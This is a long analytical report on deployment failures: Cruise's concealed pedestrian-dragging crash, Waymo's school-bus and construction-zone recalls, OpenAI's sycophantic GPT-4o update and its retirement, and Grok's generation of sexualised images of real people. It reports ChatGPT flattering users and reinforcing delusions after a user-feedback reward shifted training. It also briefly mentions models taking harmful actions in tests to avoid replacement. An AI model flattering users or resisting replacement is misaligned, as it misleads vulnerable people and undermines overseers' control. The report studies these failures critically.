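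The next day, Cruise staff met officials from the DMV, the city and the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). More than 100 employees already knew that the car had dragged the woman, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate. The staff planned to play the full video and let the officials see for themselves. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody described the dragging. The DMV said that it learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video only on 13 October, but Cruise disputed this.

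Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise paid to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation. The report, a written account to NHTSA, left out the dragging.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits with immediate effect. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) set no end date. Cruise stopped its driverless service in other states two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how the software responds after a collision. The penalties followed in 2024:

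- $112,500 to the CPUC
- $1.5 million to NHTSA, for incomplete crash reports
- a criminal fine of $500,000

Together the penalties came to about $2.1 million, very little for a business that had cost General Motors more than $10 billion. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise never returned to driverless service for the public, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. Cruise took only five weeks to prepare and file a remedy for the software, so a full account on 3 October might well have led to a short pause instead. This is uncertain because the DMV also considered the cars unsafe.

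### The federal crash-reporting order

Cruise filed its false report under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. The order applies to the manufacturers and operators it names, and it covers both driverless systems and driver-assistance systems that steer and brake while a human keeps watch. It covers a crash if the system was active at any time in the 30 seconds before. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes* lists the outcomes that require a report, which include a death, transport to hospital, an airbag deployment, and hitting a pedestrian or cyclist.

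Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update after ten days. Since the 2025 amendment, NHTSA has given them five calendar days after learning of the crash, and they report other crashes of driverless vehicles monthly. The five-day limit falls between the EU AI Act's shortest and longest limits for reporting serious incidents.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car near a school in Santa Monica braked but hit a child at low speed, causing minor injuries. Waymo notified NHTSA the same day and submitted the required report on 28 January, the last day allowed under the new reporting deadline.

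The longer deadline of five days gives a company time to check its data and send a fuller first report, but it may also delay the regulator in learning of a dangerous fault while cars are still using the same software. Neither deadline would have solved the problem with Cruise, which knew about the dragging within hours and also left it out of later reports. *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, a statement from the US consumer organisation Consumer Reports, criticised the amended order for dropping some reports and doing little about companies that underreport.

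The order also covers only crashes. If a driverless car illegally passes a stopped school bus while children are crossing but hits nobody, the order does not require its operator to report the violation.

### A recall that brought no car to a garage

In the United States, drivers in both directions must usually stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, traces the fault to an update.

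Waymo's software had long included a feature that moves the car if it is holding up a bus or another priority vehicle. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. Together, these caused some cars to treat a stopped school bus as a vehicle they were blocking and drive past it to get out of its way. Neither part was obviously dangerous alone, so change control has to include testing how new code affects unchanged functions.

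| 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Most of the fleet receives the August release |
| 22 September | First known incident, found by Waymo's own monitoring |
| October | Engineers investigate a rise in incidents and find the cause |
| 30 October | A safety committee approves an urgent fix |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs the fix in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
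| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report for 3,067 vehicles |

Every car had the new software by the time Waymo announced the recall. The word "recall" is misleading here, because legally it means that the manufacturer reports a safety defect and its remedy to NHTSA, and the remedy can be a software update. Waymo owned all the cars, so it had no other owners to notify. The report still matters because it creates a public record of the cause and commits the company to a remedy that NHTSA can later examine.

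Police had issued 12 citations over the fault by mid-November. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, or some 16 million miles over the two months when the faulty release was in wide use. At that rate, repeating a 50,000-mile test after the August update would have had only about a 4% chance of producing a citation for the fault. Waymo found the problem by monitoring its fleet, and schools in Austin, Texas, found it with cameras on their buses.

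### Did the fix work?

Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend service while children were boarding or leaving buses. Waymo refused, and claimed its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers has some basis. But the car had stopped correctly, and the software update could not fix the remote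 assistant's mistake. A safety case for a robotaxi service therefore has to cover its remote staff. California's new rules require remote assistants to hold a driving licence, but only those who drive the car remotely need a permit, according to the law firm Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified took place after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This does not by itself show that the fix failed, because the faulty release was in wide use for only two months before the fix, and almost a year has passed since. If 40 incidents happened in those two months and 60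 in the following twelve, the monthly number would have fallen from 20 to 5. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures, because NHTSA's public filing conceals the total. Waymo says that it has received no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in driverless car safety, had concluded early in the year that the recall did not fully solve the problem (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

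### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's problem with construction zones also returned after a fix, over a longer period. In April 2026 its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times. The company restricted freeway driving until it had better information about closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and began returning to freeways on 25 June with new software.

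Waymo cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes the count from Waymo's recall documents, which list no collisions or injuries. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a freeway.

The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the DMV called the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" because of the workers in those zones, and said earlier corrective action had not stopped the incidents. Waymo then withdrew from freeways in every state. Its latest recall covers 4,488 vehicles and has no final software fix, so the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways. A second recall, filed at the same time, concerns cars that did not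 stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand, a fault Waymo had already corrected.

Cruise lost its whole driverless operation in 2023, whereas Waymo was ordered off only one kind of road and still carries passengers on city streets. The more limited order suits Waymo's more limited fault. It also gives the company less reason to hide the next fault, because an operator that expects to lose its whole operation has a strong motive to disclose as little as possible.

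### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's most recent comparison, from September 2026, shows 95% fewer serious crashes than human-driven vehicles and 82% fewer crashes that cause injury. The figures cover miles with no human driver in the car (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo's researchers have described the method in journal articles. They count the crashes the company reports to NHTSA, whoever was at fault, and divide by miles driven. They calculate the human rate from police records and mileage estimates for the same areas, weighted towards the streets where Waymo drives.

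They also raise the human injury figure, because people don't report every crash to the police. Critics can reasonably ask how much of the result comes from this adjustment. If people leave a third of injury crashes unreported, the correction multiplies the human rate by 1.5. Without it, Waymo's rate would be 27% of the human rate instead of 18%, and the reduction would still be large, at 73% instead of 82%.

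The 95% figure rests on fewer events. If the human rate predicted 60 serious crashes and Waymo had 3, the reduction would be 95%, but allowing only for chance, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Even an 85% reduction would be a major improvement.

Other objections are harder to answer with arithmetic. Waymo chose the comparison and its own staff carried it out. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The total also combines many software versions, and a good average over several years is weak evidence of how safe an update installed last week is.

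It is still uncertain whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At its pace that autumn, it would have reached about 245 million by December 2026, but its fleet has since grown by nearly half, so it has probably passed Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. That figure assumes no deaths, and at least two fatal crashes had involved Waymo cars by early 2025. Other vehicles had run into the Waymo cars, but the human death rate also includes such crashes. With two deaths, the requirement rises to about 580 million miles.

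None of this covers the incidents involving school buses or closed lanes, in which no one was hurt. A regulator that looked only at crash rates would have had no reason to act on either until a car hit a child or a construction worker.

### Does staged permission cost lives?

If robotaxis are this much safer, every month of delay leaves people in cars with worse drivers. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), another RAND study, by Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most scenarios, starting earlier saved more lives, in some cases hundreds of thousands over several decades, partly because the cars improve with use.

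For a fleet of today's size, delay would directly lead to few additional deaths. Two million miles a week is 104 million a year, over which human drivers would be expected to cause about 1.1 deaths. If robotaxis prevented 80% of them, a year's delay would mean about one more death. If robotaxis replaced all driving in the United States, some three trillion miles a year, the same delay would mean about 26,000 more. The argument against delay is therefore strongest if a month lost at the beginning also postpones mass use by a month.

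California's 50,000-mile requirement hardly causes such a delay, since twenty cars that each drive 100 miles a day can meet it in 25 days. Preparing the safety case and waiting for two agencies probably takes much longer, and the state could shorten that process without exposing anyone to an untested car. Someone also needs to check the study's assumption that cars improve with use, since Waymo's August 2025 update made its cars worse around school buses.

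The freeway ban is harder to judge. Some passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway now ride with human drivers, and if Waymo is also safer on freeways, a few of them will be hurt as a result. But Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so most of its record comes from city streets. The construction workers never chose to take part, and two rounds of fixes had failed to keep the cars away from them. Waymo still tests on freeways with specialists at the wheel, so it can gather the evidence it needs to resume public rides there.

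California's earlier policy on heavy trucks is easier to criticise. Until April 2026, the state did not allow autonomous trucks of more than 10,000 pounds on its roads, even with a safety driver, so it gained no local evidence about whether they were safe.

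## ChatGPT's GPT-4o: updating and retiring a live system

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, for all of the chatbot's roughly 500 million weekly users within two days. The model kept its name, but the new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. When one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT answered that the plan had potential. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the version within days.

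OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025 and a much fuller one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, three days later. Most of what outsiders know about the update comes from the second.

### A reward for pleasing users

Late in training, the model writes answers to sample prompts. Several reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

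A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the new signal was a reasonable idea. But people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial on its own.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback. A flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user feedback has weight w and the main signal has the rest, the totals are

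candid: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once w exceeds one third. Suppose w starts at zero and each of three changes adds 0.12. Any one change alone leaves the candid answer well ahead, but all three together raise w to 0.36, and the model learns to flatter. A team that tested the changes one at a time would approve them all.

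### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI ran automated tests of the combined version's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests, which could block a release but dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged it.

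The company then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and staff compare their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new version before release, said that the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It released the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

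The A/B test could hardly have revealed the worst risk. Later in 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Among 500 million users, that share is 350,000 people. OpenAI has not published the size of the trial, but if it had 100,000 users, about 70 of them would have been in that group. Even if the new version had harmed all 70, the average rating would barely have changed, and some of them would probably have pressed thumbs-up.

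### Six days in April

| April 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | OpenAI starts the release |
| Friday 25 | All users have the new version |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 | Staff monitor use and feedback, and conclude by Sunday that the behaviour is unacceptable |
| Late on Sunday 27 | OpenAI changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation |
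| Monday 28 | OpenAI begins a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
| Tuesday 29 | OpenAI publishes its first explanation |

The new system prompt reduced the flattery quickly without changing the model. The rollback took longer because OpenAI had to keep the service stable while it replaced the model.

Users complained almost immediately after the release, though trial users had seemed content. One likely reason is that each rating covers a single answer, and a compliment that is pleasant at first may become tiresome with repetition. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use changes over time. After the release, people could also compare answers in public, which users in a quiet trial had little reason to do.

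But complaints mostly reveal what annoys people, because someone who believes a chatbot's praise has no reason to complain about it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that by March, a month before the update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had received several emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. He asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress.

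### New release rules

After the rollback, OpenAI announced several changes to how it releases updates:

- Problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, can block a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good.
- The tests before release include sycophancy.
- In some cases, volunteers try a version before everyone else gets it.
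- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

The first rule matters most, because it would have given the uneasy testers a way to stop the April release. Volunteer testers might also have helped, since enthusiasts were among the first to complain, but volunteers are unlikely to include many of the people a flattering chatbot harms. OpenAI set these rules for itself, and outsiders cannot check how often it has since blocked a release because a tester was uneasy.

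The last rule addressed OpenAI's failure to properly announce the update, which it had expected to be subtle. Altman did post on X that the company had improved the model's "intelligence and personality", but nobody could have learned from that what to watch for.

### What employees and plaintiffs add

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They learned that staff called the April version HH and that it won the A/B test partly because people who had it were more likely to come back each day. Three employees said that before HH was released, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal chat channel to discuss the version's sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI does acknowledge that staff had been discussing the risk for a while,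 so the team may not have recorded the problem as a test result.

The investigation also reported that OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, called GG, which Altman himself counted among the "too sycophant-y" ones. The company did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG then remained the default for months. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. A collection of cases like this cannot establish how often the chatbot caused a crisis or made one worse.

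The lawsuits against OpenAI go further, though their claims are allegations, not findings. The parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who took his own life, blame GPT-4o's sycophancy, which they attribute to "deliberate design choices", Fortune (2025) reported. He died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the release of HH, so that update cannot have contributed to his death. In their *First Amended Complaint*, his parents accuse OpenAI of defective design and failure to warn. Their lawyer told TIME that the company had tested GPT-4o for a week instead of months before its original launch in May 2024.

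Another plaintiff alleges that Altman personally overruled his safety team before that launch (Tech Justice Law Project, *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint*, 2026). Allan Brooks, who says ChatGPT drew him into delusions, alleges that OpenAI knew the design would harm some users and did not warn them (Tech Justice Law Project, *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, 2025).

In October 2026, eight US states also sued OpenAI, accusing it of making ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust and then reinforcing their delusions (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and pointed to its protections for teenagers. The states filed separately but share lawyers and large parts of the text (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026), so the eight complaints are not eight independent investigations.

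OpenAI's explanations cover only the April update. If the plaintiffs are right, the product had the fault from the beginning and the update only made it obvious.

### Why an update is a new deployment

Test results apply to the version tested. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, all under the same name. A person who relied on the chatbot's advice in March had no reason to think the system was different on 25 April 2025. She had not chosen the new version and could not keep the old one, unlike a hospital that stays on version 1 of its sepsis model. Each update therefore exposes people to a system that nobody has yet used at full scale, like a first release, but far more people already depend on the chatbot.

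In the EU, the test for a change to a high-risk AI system is whether it is a substantial modification. The FDA's test for a change to a medical device is whether the manufacturer planned and tested for it. Neither rule is written for general chatbots, which can change every few weeks without triggering either.

### Silent updates

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much outsiders can learn about such changes. It defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects users' experience without matching public disclosure. The change may be to the model, the system prompt, a safety filter, or the routing that determines which model answers a question.

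They scored nine providers on 29 questions, covering version names, change logs, retirement, and whether published safety tests refer to the version in use. They also looked at seven companies that host other developers' models. One researcher did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary access to each provider's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses a model. Each score has a source, a date and a quoted passage, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported the score.

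The providers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44%. OpenAI got the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a fixed version that customers can keep using | 5 of 9 |
| Names the exact version it evaluated | 1 of 9, in part |
| Lets an outsider verify that the model in use is the one it evaluated | 0 of 9 |
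| Discloses which dated version runs in its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Has terms that permit independent benchmarking | 3 of 9 |

Customers who use GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, can't tell whether OpenAI's published safety results apply to their version. OpenAI's safety report covers models called "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers can select a version dated 7 August 2025 through the API. OpenAI did not specify in the report which dated version it tested. Even if the names matched, customers would have to take OpenAI's word for it, because they can't check that the model, prompt and filters are the same. DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, kept one model name through ten successive releases in 19 months.

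Better disclosure is technically possible. Replicate, one of the hosting companies, labels each version with a code computed from its contents. The code changes if the contents change, so an evaluator who has recorded it can later check whether the version is still the same.

The scorecard has limits. A second person checked the evidence but did not score the providers independently, and the paper is inconsistent about whether three or four providers document changes in a model's behaviour. Because Abraham and Bucknall used only public evidence, a provider can score zero for a practice it follows but doesn't disclose. For example, OpenAI surely knows which version it tested. Restricted access to Meta's API during part of the study may also have lowered Meta's score. The scorecard measures disclosure rather than safety, so a provider could earn full marks for carefully documenting a harmful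 update.

### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall also propose three kinds of change that should oblige a provider to act:

- **Capability:** the model's benchmark results or its refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts shift beyond a threshold, or it gains a dangerous ability. The provider must repeat the full evaluation.
- **Drift:** the model's answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a threshold. The provider must update its documentation.
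- **Component:** the provider changes a part around the model, such as the system prompt, a filter or the routing. It must log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

The thresholds are still undecided, and a provider could tune its model to behave well on the chosen prompts while its behavior changes on other prompts. The researchers suggest rotating the prompts or letting trusted outsiders use secret ones, which would reduce the problem but not remove it. They also want legal protection for people who benchmark models in the public interest.

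In April 2025, the capability trigger probably would not have applied, since HH did well on the existing tests. The drift trigger probably would have applied if the prompts included requests for personal advice, but it would have required only new documentation. The component trigger would clearly have covered Sunday night's change to the system prompt. OpenAI would therefore have had to disclose the emergency fix, but might not have had to run any new safety tests on the faulty update. To close this gap, the rules would also need to list behaviours, including sycophancy, that a provider must test before every update.

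### Fix first or test first?

Providers can object that mandatory testing would delay repairs. If OpenAI had needed to run two weeks of tests before changing anything, hundreds of millions of people would have spent those weeks using a version the company knew was faulty. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist the triggers they propose partly because silent updates give providers flexibility, and that flexibility is useful in an emergency.

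However, quick fixes can go wrong too. OpenAI's rollback to GG left users with another sycophantic model. Automated tests for sycophancy can be quick, and Anthropic, a competing developer, had built one in 2022. OpenAI could have run such a test on both HH and GG that weekend. Effects that develop slowly are harder to test for. To study how ChatGPT affects people's well-being, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had 981 people use it daily for a month, and no company can repeat such a study before each update.

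A sensible rule would treat repairs and new releases differently. A provider could restore an earlier version or narrow the model's behaviour at once, disclose the change the same day and run the tests within the following week. An update that adds features or changes the model's personality would have to pass the tests first and reach users in stages. HH reached all users in two days, whereas Waymo took almost two weeks to install an urgent fix on about 3,000 cars. Some companies would call ordinary updates repairs, so the rule would work only if outsiders could see the log.

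### Removed, restored and retired

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025 with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, but some people found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that GPT-4o disappeared from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched, and that after paying customers protested, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) adds that OpenAI restored the model only for paying subscribers.

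The second removal was final. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave users 15 days. The company said that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate demand, because most users could no longer choose the model. Even 0.1% would be 400,000 people if ChatGPT had 400 million daily users.

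Business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks longer than other ChatGPT users, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Old conversations continued with a newer model. Developers got much more time, as GPT-4o leaves the API on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), which reported the date 86 days beforehand.

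Companies reasonably get time to test their software with a new model, but a person who confides in a chatbot every evening may also need time, and OpenAI had known since August how strongly some of these users would react. A short notice period could be justified because the model they wanted to keep was at the centre of the lawsuits, but OpenAI did not give that reason. It wrote that retiring old models lets it focus on improving the ones most people use. In November 2026, OpenAI set a retirement date for a newer model, GPT-5.6. *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reports that users again called the change painful.

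### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic has published a more general commitment in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. The dates listed there show that it announced Claude Opus 3's retirement 189 days before it took effect in January 2026, but gave only 60 to 62 days' notice for each retirement announced in 2026. The schedule covers the API and similar services for developers, so it should be compared with the at least 86 days' notice that OpenAI gave GPT-4o's API customers, not the 15 days it gave ChatGPT users.

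In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company also promises to keep the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. This makes a retirement reversible. Anthropic will also write a report on each retired model and interview the model about its use and its preferences, though it does not promise to act on them. It gives several reasons:

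- Some users value a particular model.
- Researchers need old models for comparison.
- In fictional test scenarios, some of its models took harmful actions to avoid replacement.
- Models might have interests of their own, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, knew of no other laboratory that had gone this far, but thought giving people access to old models was the harder problem. Stored weights are no use to a customer who can't run them. Anthropic has kept Claude Opus 3 available to paying users since its retirement, and to developers on request. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* doesn't promise the same for other models, because the cost rises with each model the company keeps running.

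Some GPT-4o users want a different solution. They were still campaigning eight months after the model left ChatGPT, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. In October, one campaigner proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models, without the training data or methods, so that people could run them at no cost to the company. Researchers would also benefit, and anyone could check which version they had. But OpenAI could never withdraw a model once its weights were public, so if it had published HH, people could still be using it.

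## Grok's image editing: harm to people who never used the system

In late December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI gave its chatbot Grok a feature for editing pictures on X, Musk's social network. A user could ask for a change to a photo in a few words, and Grok posted the result on X. Many users had it edit photos of real people, including children, to undress them or show them in sexual poses. The people in these pictures may never have used Grok or X, so they could not avoid the harm by quitting, as someone who disliked ChatGPT's flattery could.

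### What a short test would have found

Outsiders know about Grok's safeguards mainly from leaked documents and lawsuits. According to internal documents cited in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026), Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. By the end of the year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. People suing xAI allege that it left out industry-standard guardrails and trained the model on images of child abuse.

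Grok's failure was common enough for a short test to reveal, unlike the situation in Cruise's crash, which was too rare to show up in test driving. If Grok carried out half of all requests to undress someone in a photo, a tester who tried ten would have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of seeing only refusals. Two people could run that test in an afternoon, so either nobody ran it or the result didn't stop the release.

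### Three million images in eleven days

The main estimate of scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of them were sexualised. The New York Times (2026) adds that 101 were sexualised images of children. Each sampled image stands for 230 others, so the estimates are

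12,995 × 230 ≈ 3.0 million sexualised images

101 × 230 ≈ 23,000 sexualised images of children

Sampling error could change the first figure by only about 30,000 either way. The second is based on far fewer cases and could plausibly be anywhere from 19,000 to 28,000. The figure of 23,000 is the middle of that range, although Vergnolle writes "at least" 23,000.

Errors in sorting the images could matter more. Heise online's *Analyses* reports that the CCDH used AI to help classify its sample. If the analysis wrongly classified one image in a thousand as showing a child, about 20 of the 101 images in that category would be mistakes. The number of victims is unknown because a finished image doesn't show whether the person in it agreed, and one person may appear in hundreds of images.

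The New York Times made its own estimate from 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. One AI model picked out images of women, another classified them as sexual or not, and people checked a selection by hand. The newspaper's cautious estimate was 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The two estimates are closer per day than in total, at 200,000 a day for the newspaper and about 270,000 for the CCDH, which also counted images of men and children.

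### The January restrictions

Nolan (2026) reported that X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers on 9 January. TechSpot (2026) presumed that the company expected people to behave better once it had their names and card details. But anyone could still make images in the separate Grok app, which doesn't post them publicly. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that non-subscribers could also still edit images.

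On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. It would also block such images where they are illegal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *xAI Moves to Rein in Grok After Backlash Over Explicit Images* (2026). The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the block wasn't working yet. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, Grok's separate app reportedly kept undressing people in photos. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people after users told it the subjects did not consent, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

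Both restrictions closed some routes to the model and left others open. Blocking by location also depends on where the user is, so it doesn't protect a woman in London if the person editing her photo lives in a country where such images are legal.

### What the people in the pictures could do

An organisation can meet its duties to give notice, explanation and remedy only if it knows whom it has affected. Amsterdam had its applicants' addresses, and a hospital knows who its patients are. But xAI received the photo and prompt from somebody else, had no contract with the person in the photo, and often had no way to tell her what Grok had made. xAI couldn't rely on user ratings to detect the harm either, because the users who made these images got what they had asked for.

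She could ask X to remove the picture, but only after she had found it. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) criticises EU law for depending on victims in this way. It also points out that the law sets no fixed deadline for removal, whereas newer rules in the United States and the UK require platforms to take down such images within 48 hours. Even 48 hours is slow for a tool like Grok, which at its average January rate would make another 550,000 sexualised images in that time.

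Pages hosting sexual deepfakes can stay in search results after they are removed. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found sexual deepfakes linked to 46 women and four men. For 26 members, search engines still listed pages on domains that no longer existed, in some cases because authorities had seized them. The websites were mostly specialised, so the results are weak evidence of how quickly X removed Grok's pictures.

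In the UK she could also go to the police. According to Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator, sharing an intimate image of someone without consent was already a crime, even if the image was made with AI, but creating or requesting such an image of an adult became one only on 6 February 2026. The new offence therefore did not cover the pictures made in January. Even possessing such an image of a child was illegal. Ofcom doesn't itself order platforms to delete particular posts. It referred adults to a helpline for victims of intimate image abuse and children to a service that helps get pictures removed.

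Data protection law suits her situation better, because it protects anyone whose personal data a company uses, whether or not they have an account. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened an investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It covers how the companies developed and deployed Grok, including whether they had suitable safeguards against harmful images. Seck and Maier (2026) report that European authorities also opened a data protection case.

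Civil claims offer compensation, but they are slow, and the plaintiff has to show who is responsible. The lawsuits against xAI may establish whether a company owes damages to people who never dealt with it.

### Ofcom's investigation

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, demanded an explanation by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. This was quick for a regulator, but at the average rate Grok would have generated more than a million sexualised images between the first contact and the deadline.

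Ofcom's investigation concerns X's duties under the Online Safety Act. A platform must assess the risk that people in the UK will see illegal content, take steps to stop them seeing it, and remove it quickly. As Ofcom explained when it opened the case, a platform must also update its risk assessment before making any significant change to its service. Adding an image editor to a social network seems clearly to be such a change, so this duty is close to a check before first use. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

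The Act has a large gap because it covers only services on which users share content with each other, search services and publishers of pornography. Ofcom could investigate pictures on X, but in February it concluded that it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app, even though the model could produce the same picture in both places.

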